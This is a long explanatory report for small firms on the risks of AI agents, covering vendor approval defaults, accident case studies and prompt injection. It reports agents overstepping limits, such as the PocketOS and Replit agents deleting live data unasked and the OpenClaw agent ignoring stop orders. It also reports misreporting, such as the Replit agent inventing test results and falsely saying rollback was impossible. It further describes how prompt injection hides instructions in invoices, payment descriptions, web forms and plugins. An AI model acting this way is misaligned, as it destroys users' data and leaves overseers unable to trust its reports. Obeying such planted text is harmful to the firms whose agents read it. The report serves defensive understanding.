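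The change also makes it harder to rely on Anthropic's promise, made at the launch of Claude for Small Business, that owners would give approval before anything "sends, posts, or pays". That promise was compatible with letting owners run a workflow end to end, as long as the apps asked by default and an owner had to choose to loosen the setting. In Auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" can send an email without asking.

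The approval step now depends largely on the workflow's written instructions. In the payroll workflow, Claude drafts the reminders and the owner reads them, and Anthropic promises that "Nothing sends until you say so." But the instructions cannot block Claude from using a tool, and they don't apply when the owner types a request without using the workflow.

Anthropic's current sales page says that Claude prepares payroll for the owner to submit and files nothing itself. It also says that a customer who writes at 9 p.m. will get a reply with two possible meeting times before the owner wakes up. An owner who wants that reply to go out overnight has to let Claude send it without prior approval.

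### Other companies' defaults

By default, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in one folder, with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that needs the network. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode if the folder has no version control, which programmers use to record earlier versions and undo changes. A small firm's folder of invoices would usually lack version control.

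Codex also has an automated check, called Auto-review, but users have to turn it on. It reviews only actions that already need approval, such as those that cross the fence. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the fence and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After these refusals, Codex found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

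Confining an agent to one folder suits programming better than office work, because a programmer's agent can do a great deal inside that folder, while sending an email or paying a bill always affects someone outside it. Codex always asks for approval before using a connector tool that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, and it may also ask before using other tools labelled as having side effects. A small firm's protection therefore depends partly on how accurately the makers have labelled their tools.

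ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, has more cautious default settings than Claude in the browser. MacStories reports that, by default, its cloud browser needs the user's approval before using each website and separate confirmation for consequential actions. Users can instead let ChatGPT assess each site for relevance and risk, or they can always allow access, which OpenAI discourages. With connected apps, a task pauses if an action requires approval, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

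OpenAI requires human approval by default for write actions by agents that a whole team can share. An agent's builder can change this default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. A colleague who uses the agent later may not know which setting the builder chose.

Mistral, a French AI company, comes closest to the promise Anthropic made at launch. Mistral's agent, Work, waits for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. In the coffee-machine example, it would have interrupted the owner nine times, once for each write.

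Coding agents vary even more in their controls, so you can learn little about what will stop a product from the word "agent" on its label. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex combines written rules, an AI reviewer and restrictions enforced by the computer's operating system. At the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps.

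### How often people leave the checks on

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

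The first two figures are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. When it checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message could look like supervision when the agent was only analysing it. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

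The 0.8% figure is even less useful for an office. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, while finance, sales and customer service made up only a few percent each. Because the sample counts calls, one long coding job with hundreds of small edits also counts for more than a short job that ends with an email. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, four of the coffee-machine agent's 14 calls (29%) were irreversible.

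In data that Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about commands. In the earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

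These users are mostly programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of their files. The figures also predate the new default. An owner whose agent sends email has more reason to keep the checks on, but faces the same stream of prompts. Anthropic says its automated check is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

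## How an agent goes wrong with no attacker involved

An agent can email the wrong customer, delete the wrong file or reveal a bank balance while trying to do what its user asked. These accidents fall into five broad kinds, and each could happen at the coffee-machine firm.

| Kind of failure | How it could happen at the coffee-machine firm |
|---|---|
| A wrong guess about something the instruction leaves open | The agent counts a bill that is one day late as "overdue" |
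| The wrong record, or too many records | It merges two different customers with the same surname |
| More access than the task needs | It opens a job applicant's CV while searching the mailbox for complaints |
| An improvised way round an obstacle | The email connector fails, so it sends the reminders from the owner's personal account |
| A false report of success | It reports four reminders sent when one of them bounced |

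One accident often combines several of these, but they are worth separating because they need different safeguards. For example, a clearer instruction prevents some wrong guesses, but it doesn't remove an old password that the agent can find in a folder.

### Wrong guesses and lost instructions

Instructions in ordinary language leave details open, and the agent has to fill them in. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), describes a shopper who wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paying with the refund from the first swimsuit and skipping the usual confirmation step. The report is second-hand and does not name the agent, but a similar mistake is easy to imagine in an office, where "sort out the paper order" could mean preparing the order or placing it.

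Some guesses have no basis in the instruction. In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18 that the agent had put in the basket, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and the agent agreed that it had added the eggs for no reason.

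If an owner asks an agent what went wrong, the model writes its explanation from whatever text it still has. It may have no record of why it acted, so the explanation may be a guess.

An agent can also lose a clear instruction partway through a job. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, connected OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her approval. Because the inbox was large, the software condensed the conversation to save space and dropped the instruction to wait. According to FAUN.dev, the agent then followed the only goal it still had, which was to clean the inbox. It began deleting messages quickly and continued despite the orders to stop that Yue sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

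Yue called this a rookie mistake. The agent had been able to delete mail from the start, and the only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. A block on the delete tool in the settings would have stayed in place. She also couldn't stop the agent from her phone, which matters to any owner who leaves an agent running in the office while visiting a customer.

### The wrong record, or too many records

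Around the start of October 2026, an agent posted the personal bank balances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, in his company's Slack channel for executives. The agent was Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The post, which appeared under Mac's own name, was a "monthly financial audit" that detailed his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*.

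The audit may have been what Mac wanted, but it appeared in the wrong place. Reports differ on how it got there. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, writes that several agents shared one cloud computer, while InternetUA blames a mix-up between chat names. Both could be true, since agents that share a computer may have access to both private and company conversations, and two similar names would then be enough to cause the leak.

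Either connection would have been fairly safe alone, because the agent needed the bank account to see the balances and Slack to post them to Mac's colleagues. With both, it also needed to check whether the information was suitable for the people about to receive it. When Mac complained, the bot offered to delete the post if it was still up. Deleting it could limit the number of readers, but anyone who had already read it would still know the balances.

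Customers' details can leak in the same way. Landymore also mentions a man who said Meta's Muse agent gave his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace, without his knowledge, and sent them to his door. The address was correct, and a seller often has to give it to a buyer eventually, but the agent gave it to people he had not approved. Many small firms operate from the owner's home, so an agent that arranges collections could do the same to them.

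In other accidents, the agent acts on too many records. Agents often select records with a filter, such as "no activity for two years", and a filter that is slightly too broad can match thousands. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Anthropic's automated check stopped the commands before they ran.

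The coffee-machine agent archived 41 contacts in one tool call, and archiving 4,100 would also have taken one call. An employee archiving them by hand would probably have noticed by the tenth name that something was wrong. An agent that sends one bulk request can't notice a mistake partway through and stop.

### More access than the task needs

Agents tend to take more access than they need because requesting too little makes the next step fail and forces them to try again, while requesting too much rarely causes an error and nothing in the result shows the excess. This helps explain the incident at Anthropic in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing and it sought full administrative control.

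An agent can cause harm by reading too much, even if it changes nothing. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It exposed live passwords by instead reading all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. Udinmwen also reports that an assistant read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions and exposed access tokens for an HR system, and that warnings from earlier sessions had no effect.

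The research seems to come from NordLayer, which sells security products, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. The repetition is the most useful detail. An employee who was warned after pasting the payroll password into a report would probably remember the warning, but an agent can repeat the mistake if it starts a new session without a saved note of the warning.

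### Improvising after an obstacle

Agents usually try another way when a step fails. This makes them useful, but it also means they may get around an obstacle that was protecting the firm.

In another incident at Anthropic, Claude had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This can look reasonable because both places store files, but only the internal drive keeps them inside the company. The automated check blocked the upload and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

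A missing password can have a similar effect. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes using Claude Code from a Mac Mini in August 2026, assuming that the login for a WordPress website was stored there. It was stored only on Furze's MacBook, but Claude carried on anyway. Most employees would have asked for the password, but an agent instructed to keep working can treat a missing login as one more fault to get past.

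In the accident at PocketOS, a coding agent with too much access improvised and guessed wrong. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

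The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the volume that held the live data.

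Two kinds of safeguard failed. Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. These rules were text for the model to read, so they could not block anything. Railway had a stronger protection, a 48-hour window to undo deletions, but only in its dashboard. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

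Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Articles that rely only on Crane's first post make the loss look permanent. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed all the recent backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS still lost a weekend, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

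The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, criticises PocketOS for storing the token in its code. All of them have a point. A firm with no programmers can have the same weakness if its agent can open a spreadsheet of passwords.

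When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism warns that Crane's account depends heavily on this explanation, which may be no more reliable than the one for the eggs. Railway also published the deletion request, so there is no doubt that the agent made it.

Railway now delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours as well. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP connector, arguing that its fixed set of tools means "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too optimistic, because the coffee-machine agent had only fixed tools and still archived 41 contacts the owner might have wanted to keep.

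### Reports of success that did not happen

An agent's final report is also text that the model writes, and in most office jobs no software checks it against the firm's records. Some errors are innocent. For example, the agent may report an email as delivered when the email service has only confirmed accepting it. In a long job, the agent may lose track of which customers it has already dealt with. A report may also be accurate but incomplete, as when the coffee-machine agent did not mention the archived contacts.

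An older case shows how an agent's false report can make an accident worse. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it could write to the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore them. Lemkin tried the function anyway, and it worked.

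Anyone who had believed the agent might have spent days retyping those records. Lemkin said it had also covered up faults earlier in the project with invented data and false test results. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments would not affect real records.

Training can encourage false reports. Developers train agents partly by rewarding work that passes an automatic check, and a model can learn to pass the check without doing the work. Models also tend to favour their own output, so asking an agent to check its own report is a weak test.

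### How good the work is

An agent's poor judgement can cost a firm money even if every tool works. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it had not researched the price. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

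In another trial, journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked an agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were testing what they could persuade it to do, but real customers also haggle, and some will claim that a colleague promised them a discount.

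Project Vend used a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so its losses are weak evidence of how well a current agent would run a shop. They are still a good example of errors that are hard to find in a log, because a sale below cost looks the same there as a profitable one unless the reader knows what the item cost.

### How common accidents are

Nobody can work out an accident rate from the published stories. Crane, Mac, Yue, Smith and Lemkin all work in technology or invest in it, and they described their accidents to large audiences online. A plumber whose agent archives the wrong customers may never notice, and the mistake is unlikely to make the news. Crane lists other accidents with Cursor, including one in which a user lost a dissertation while looking for duplicate articles, but these are only leads to investigate.

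Anthropic has better data on serious harm, but only from Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions date from May and June 2026, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity.

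Among flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in Auto mode. Both percentages would be much lower across all sessions, because these were the ones the safety systems had flagged. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work. Still, an agent can cause serious harm nobody asked for while a person is approving its actions.

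### The arithmetic of long tasks

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that success at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 14 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 87% | 37% |
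| 99.5% | 95% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The coffee-machine agent made 14 tool calls. If each call were 99% reliable, about 13% of its runs would contain at least one error. If the owner scheduled the job every Monday, about seven runs a year would go wrong.

This calculation holds only if agents never repair their errors, and they do repair some. It therefore doesn't show that agents cannot do long jobs, although people often use it to argue this. If an agent with 99% reliability per step repaired half of its mistakes, its effective reliability would be 99.5% per step, and it would complete 61% of hundred-step jobs without a lasting error. If it repaired nine out of ten, it would complete 90%.

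An agent can repair more of its errors when the feedback after each step reveals them. A coding agent can learn of a mistake from a failed test, but an agent that emails a gym to request payment gets the same confirmation whether or not the gym owed the money. An agent may therefore correct itself less often in office work than in programming, even with the same model.

Errors also tend to come in groups. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied automated repair systems, notes that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Abdelwahab has seen this too, and says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

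The number of jobs an agent gets wrong depends on how its errors are grouped, as well as how many it makes. Suppose an agent does ten jobs of 100 steps each and gets ten of the thousand steps wrong, so its reliability per step is 99%. If the errors fall at random, six or seven of the jobs will typically contain at least one. If all ten follow from the same bad assumption in one job, the other nine jobs will have no errors. An owner could watch the agent do those nine jobs, reasonably conclude that it was safe, and then have it send ten customers the wrong bill.

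The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. If the coffee-machine agent fails to load the list of contacts, it can try again, but it cannot take back an email to the wrong customer. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a job could do. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the database with a single request.

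## How text written by outsiders can redirect an agent

People outside the firm can also cause an agent to do harm. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will read, such as an email, an invoice or a web page, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of its user's. If an agent reads the firm's mail, anyone who can email the firm can try this without a password.

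### How a model mistakes content for instructions

A language model receives the owner's request and the text of any email it opens in the same stream. Most business software keeps commands and data apart, so an accounting package stores a customer's message without treating it as a command. A model has no such barrier, so it has to work out which parts of the text to act on, and it can get this wrong.

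Suppose the coffee-machine owner asks the agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains instructions for AI assistants to drop their task and send money to a certain account. Anthropic uses a similar example. The agent should treat the instructions as something a stranger wrote and mention them in the summary. If the attack works, the agent treats them as a request from the owner and tries to make the payment.

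The owner may never see the paragraph, because attackers can write it in white or tiny letters, or in characters that email programs don't display. The owner sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent also reads the hidden text.

Harnesses label each piece of text by its source, and developers train models to give the user's messages more authority than tool results. This works only if the labels are right. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw on a real server with live test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tested the agent with five models. Their email attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. In group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, every attack succeeded against every model, because OpenClaw gave every group member's messages the same label as the user's. An owner who added this agent to a WhatsApp group with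 suppliers would have let any of them give it orders.

### The two conditions

According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if the agent can both read content from outside the firm's control and do something that harms the firm. Removing either ability makes an attack much harder.

The coffee-machine agent meets both conditions, since it reads the mailbox and can send email. The firm could remove the first condition by closing the mailbox to the agent, or the second by blocking its write tools. Blocking write tools is better for most office work, because a firm has to read what its customers and suppliers send.

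Blocking write tools doesn't remove all the danger, because the owner may act on a false report. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email that the security company Barracuda found. Its hidden text directed the AI summarising the inbox to add an urgent item about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who believed the summary would send the money to the attacker, without the agent using a write tool.

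Attackers can also put instructions in bank records. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant in a Dutch bank's app by sending €0.02 to a customer account with instructions in the description line. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant delivered a phishing message. Their company sells protection for AI agents, but the test shows that an outsider can put text in front of an agent for a few cents.

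A firm can also split a job between two agents. Agentic CPA, a website about AI in accounting, suggests that an agent with no tools read each invoice and extract the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. A second agent, which can pay, receives only those fields, not the email. A date or an amount leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But this setup does not detect forged bills, because the first agent can accurately copy a fraudulent amount.

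### Where outsiders can write to a small firm

| Where the text arrives | Who can write it | What an attacker might try | How to remove a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inbox | Anyone with the address | Make the agent forward private emails or a false invoice | Let the agent draft, but block sending and forwarding |
| Supplier invoices | Anyone who can imitate a supplier | Change the bank details for the next payment | Keep payments and supplier records out of the agent's reach |
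| Customer reviews | Any customer, or someone posing as one | Obtain a refund or discount | Don't give refund tools to the agent that reads reviews |
| Web forms | Any visitor to the website | Make the agent look up other customers | Let the agent see only the new enquiry |

The inbox is the most obvious target. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security detected on 22 October. Financial controllers received false invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from their own chief executives. Hidden text told any agent reading the email to forward the invoice to an accounts address at the same company, where it would have arrived from a colleague. When Sublime tested the email on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting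 it.

Web forms are easier to overlook because their contents often go straight into the customer database, where they look like the firm's own records. Reco, a security company, planted a false internal note in a sales enquiry that an agent running Claude Fable 5 would read. The agent had standing instructions to treat such fields as data and never follow instructions in them. It still looked up another company's deals, and explained that it was making sure the user would not interfere with an existing sale.

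Agents that use a browser are almost always exposed to content written by outsiders and able to act on it. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document or advertisement can contain an attack, and that the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

### Training, scanning and checking

AI companies try to stop prompt injection at several points, including by training models to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, even ones that sound urgent or official. OpenAI also built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses. In August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user, succeeded. In OpenAI's tests of attacks hidden in content, the kind that reaches a firm's inbox, the success rate was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent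 Risks*.

Vendors also scan incoming content. Anthropic, for example, scans tool results. Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A scanner can miss an attack with unfamiliar wording, and it has little to detect in a forged invoice with no hidden instruction.

If the owner asked for a summary of the inbox, the automated action check should block a payment to a stranger. An action that resembles the task is harder to catch. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to look for urgent emails. An instruction hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking messages as read is a normal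 part of sorting an inbox. Similarly, paying a forged bill fits an owner's request to pay this week's bills.

Fixed rules outside the model do not depend on its judgement. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for suspicious text, and rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or held it for a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this combination stopped every attack in their test and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls on a separate set of harmless tasks. They had written seven of the rules with these attacks in mind, so other attacks might get through. Still, the low number of interruptions suggests that a small firm could have rules for a few dangerous tools without facing constant prompts.

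### Why plugins widen the exposure

A *plugin* is a package that can contain connectors, instruction files and additional agents. Installing one can create both conditions for an attack at once, even if its maker is honest. For example, a plugin for managing reviews might give the agent text written by strangers and a tool for issuing refunds.

The plugin also contains text written by an outsider, and a dishonest maker can hide instructions in the tool descriptions that the model reads. The security company Promptfoo summarises an experiment in which several coding agents accepted tool descriptions with hidden instructions, and one version of Cursor was vulnerable to all four kinds of attack tested. An instruction file from an unknown website carries a similar risk, because the owner installs it so that the agent will follow it.

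Some connectors run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program. A malicious one can read files directly, without having to trick the model. Anthropic recommends using only verified extensions from its directory. It also offers to scan skills and plugins for malicious content, but only on its Enterprise plan, so a five-person firm has to rely on the directory and its own judgement.

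### The Trajectory Labs tests

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios on Claude Code and Codex, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, stolen login details or committed financial fraud. Anthropic published the results:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in Auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% |
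| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed (average for Anthropic's latest models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the models resisted almost every attack without help, leaving only about two for the other safeguards to stop. This is good evidence that the models' training works, but it shows little about Anthropic's automated check. Codex's check had more attacks to stop, and switching from full access to Auto-review cut the successes from 137 of 720 to 42.

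The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By a common rule of thumb, after *n* independent attempts without a success, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is about 0.4% here. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

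Anthropic paid for the evaluation but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the tested models, though a determined attacker would. It is unclear which company this favoured. Attacks built for one Claude model may work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, but Anthropic had time to correct the older model's weaknesses.

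The tests also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so the finished products may do better. OpenAI updated Auto-review around the start of August and has since released newer models, including the one described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. The figures therefore don't reliably show which company's agent is safer now.

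Independent researchers soon found attacks outside the test set. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes one that defeated the automatic modes of both Claude Code and Codex. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes another, by Johann Rehberger, that reportedly worked against Claude Code 80% of the time.

### Results from other tests

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest with the security company Gray Swan, several AI companies, and government institutes from Britain and the US. Its 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. For most attacks, success required the agent to do something harmful and show no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so their attacks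 were easier than real ones would be.

Newer models are harder to redirect with text written by outsiders. In August 2025, 23.6% of Anthropic's test attacks worked against its Chrome agent without added protection (Willison, 2025). With Opus 5, none worked in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, their success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

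The number of attempts matters because an attacker can email a firm as often as they like. VentureBeat reported on February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attack on computer use worked 17.8% of the time with one try and no safeguards. Attackers given 200 tries succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed. The way an agent reaches a firm's software can therefore matter as much as the model it uses.

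Sublime Security sells protection against prompt injection attacks, but acknowledges in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that nobody can currently prevent them fully. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Attacks on real businesses

Criminals are trying prompt injection, but most of the attempts seen in email have targeted security filters rather than agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, found that almost all of them aimed to make AI security filters classify a malicious email as harmless. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters, a technique also used in prompt injection, to get past filters. A researcher who had seen a few dozen emails with hidden text in one week told IT Brew,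 "We did not see it work".

Attacks aimed at agents that can act are newer. The October invoice campaign is one example. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of prompt injection costing a small firm money. This is only mildly reassuring, because few small firms have yet given an agent the power to send messages or make payments, and a successful attack may leave no sign in the agent's report. A firm that paid a false invoice might blame the employee who approved it and never look for hidden text in the email.

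Ordinary invoice fraud is a much larger threat for now. In September, Microsoft (2026) described one campaign of more than a million emails asking accounts staff for nearly $50,000 each. Australia's cyber security agency, cited in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, says small firms are frequent targets because they often approve payments based on an email, without an independent check. An agent with access to the inbox also reads these emails, and if it treats one as genuine, the attacker doesn't need to hide anything.

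## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose the coffee-machine owner asks the agent to reorder twelve water filters. The agent orders twelve boxes of ten, so the firm owes $1,920 instead of $192, and the shop does not accept returns. The owner also asks the agent to offer the gym a free month's rental to make up for the broken machine, and the agent sends the offer to all 40 customers. Each customer's rental is $120 a month, so honouring the other 39 offers would cost the firm $4,680.

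The firm bears both losses at first, because the agent placed the shop order in the firm's name and made the customers a promise on its behalf. The firm can then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, its own bank or card issuer, or an insurer.

### What suppliers promise

Anthropic tells Cowork users on a help page that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases, changes to data and scheduled tasks. They are also responsible for following other websites' terms. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for all activity under their account. Under its *Commercial Terms*, a business customer owes the fees its account incurs, so a firm could have to pay for the time an agent spent causing a problem.

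Even if the firm could show that Anthropic broke the contract, it could recover little. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in the commercial terms that limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. The clause also excludes lost revenue, lost data and the cost of substitute goods. A firm that spends $100 a month could therefore recover at most $1,200, and probably nothing for the free months, because they are lost revenue. According to ConductAtlas, the consumer terms, which have covered the one-person Pro plan, cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or six months' fees.

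Other suppliers have similar limits. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped liability at the greater of $100 or 12 months' fees, and Google's at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees. Microsoft's consumer agreement capped it at one month's fees, or $10 for a free service. The three companies' standard business agreements generally set the cap at 12 months' fees. These companies revise their terms often, so an owner should check the current version for the firm's plan.

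### Whether the order and the offer bind the firm

The supplier's terms do not bind the filter shop or the 40 customers. Their claims depend on contract law, which has covered automated buyers for decades. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an *electronic agent* as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. The act allows such programs to form a contract even if nobody knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. Since the owner connected the agent to the firm's account and told it to buy filters, the shop has a strong case that the order is the firm's.

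The 1999 Act also has a rule about mistakes, but it fits this case poorly. A person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's program can sometimes cancel, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly and returns the goods. Here, the firm's own agent made the error, and the shop's checkout probably displayed the quantity before taking the order. Under general contract law, a buyer can sometimes get out of a deal if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. But an automated checkout would accept an order for 120 filters that a shopkeeper who knew the firm might have questioned.

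The best-known case about a chatbot's promises to a firm's customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket first and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

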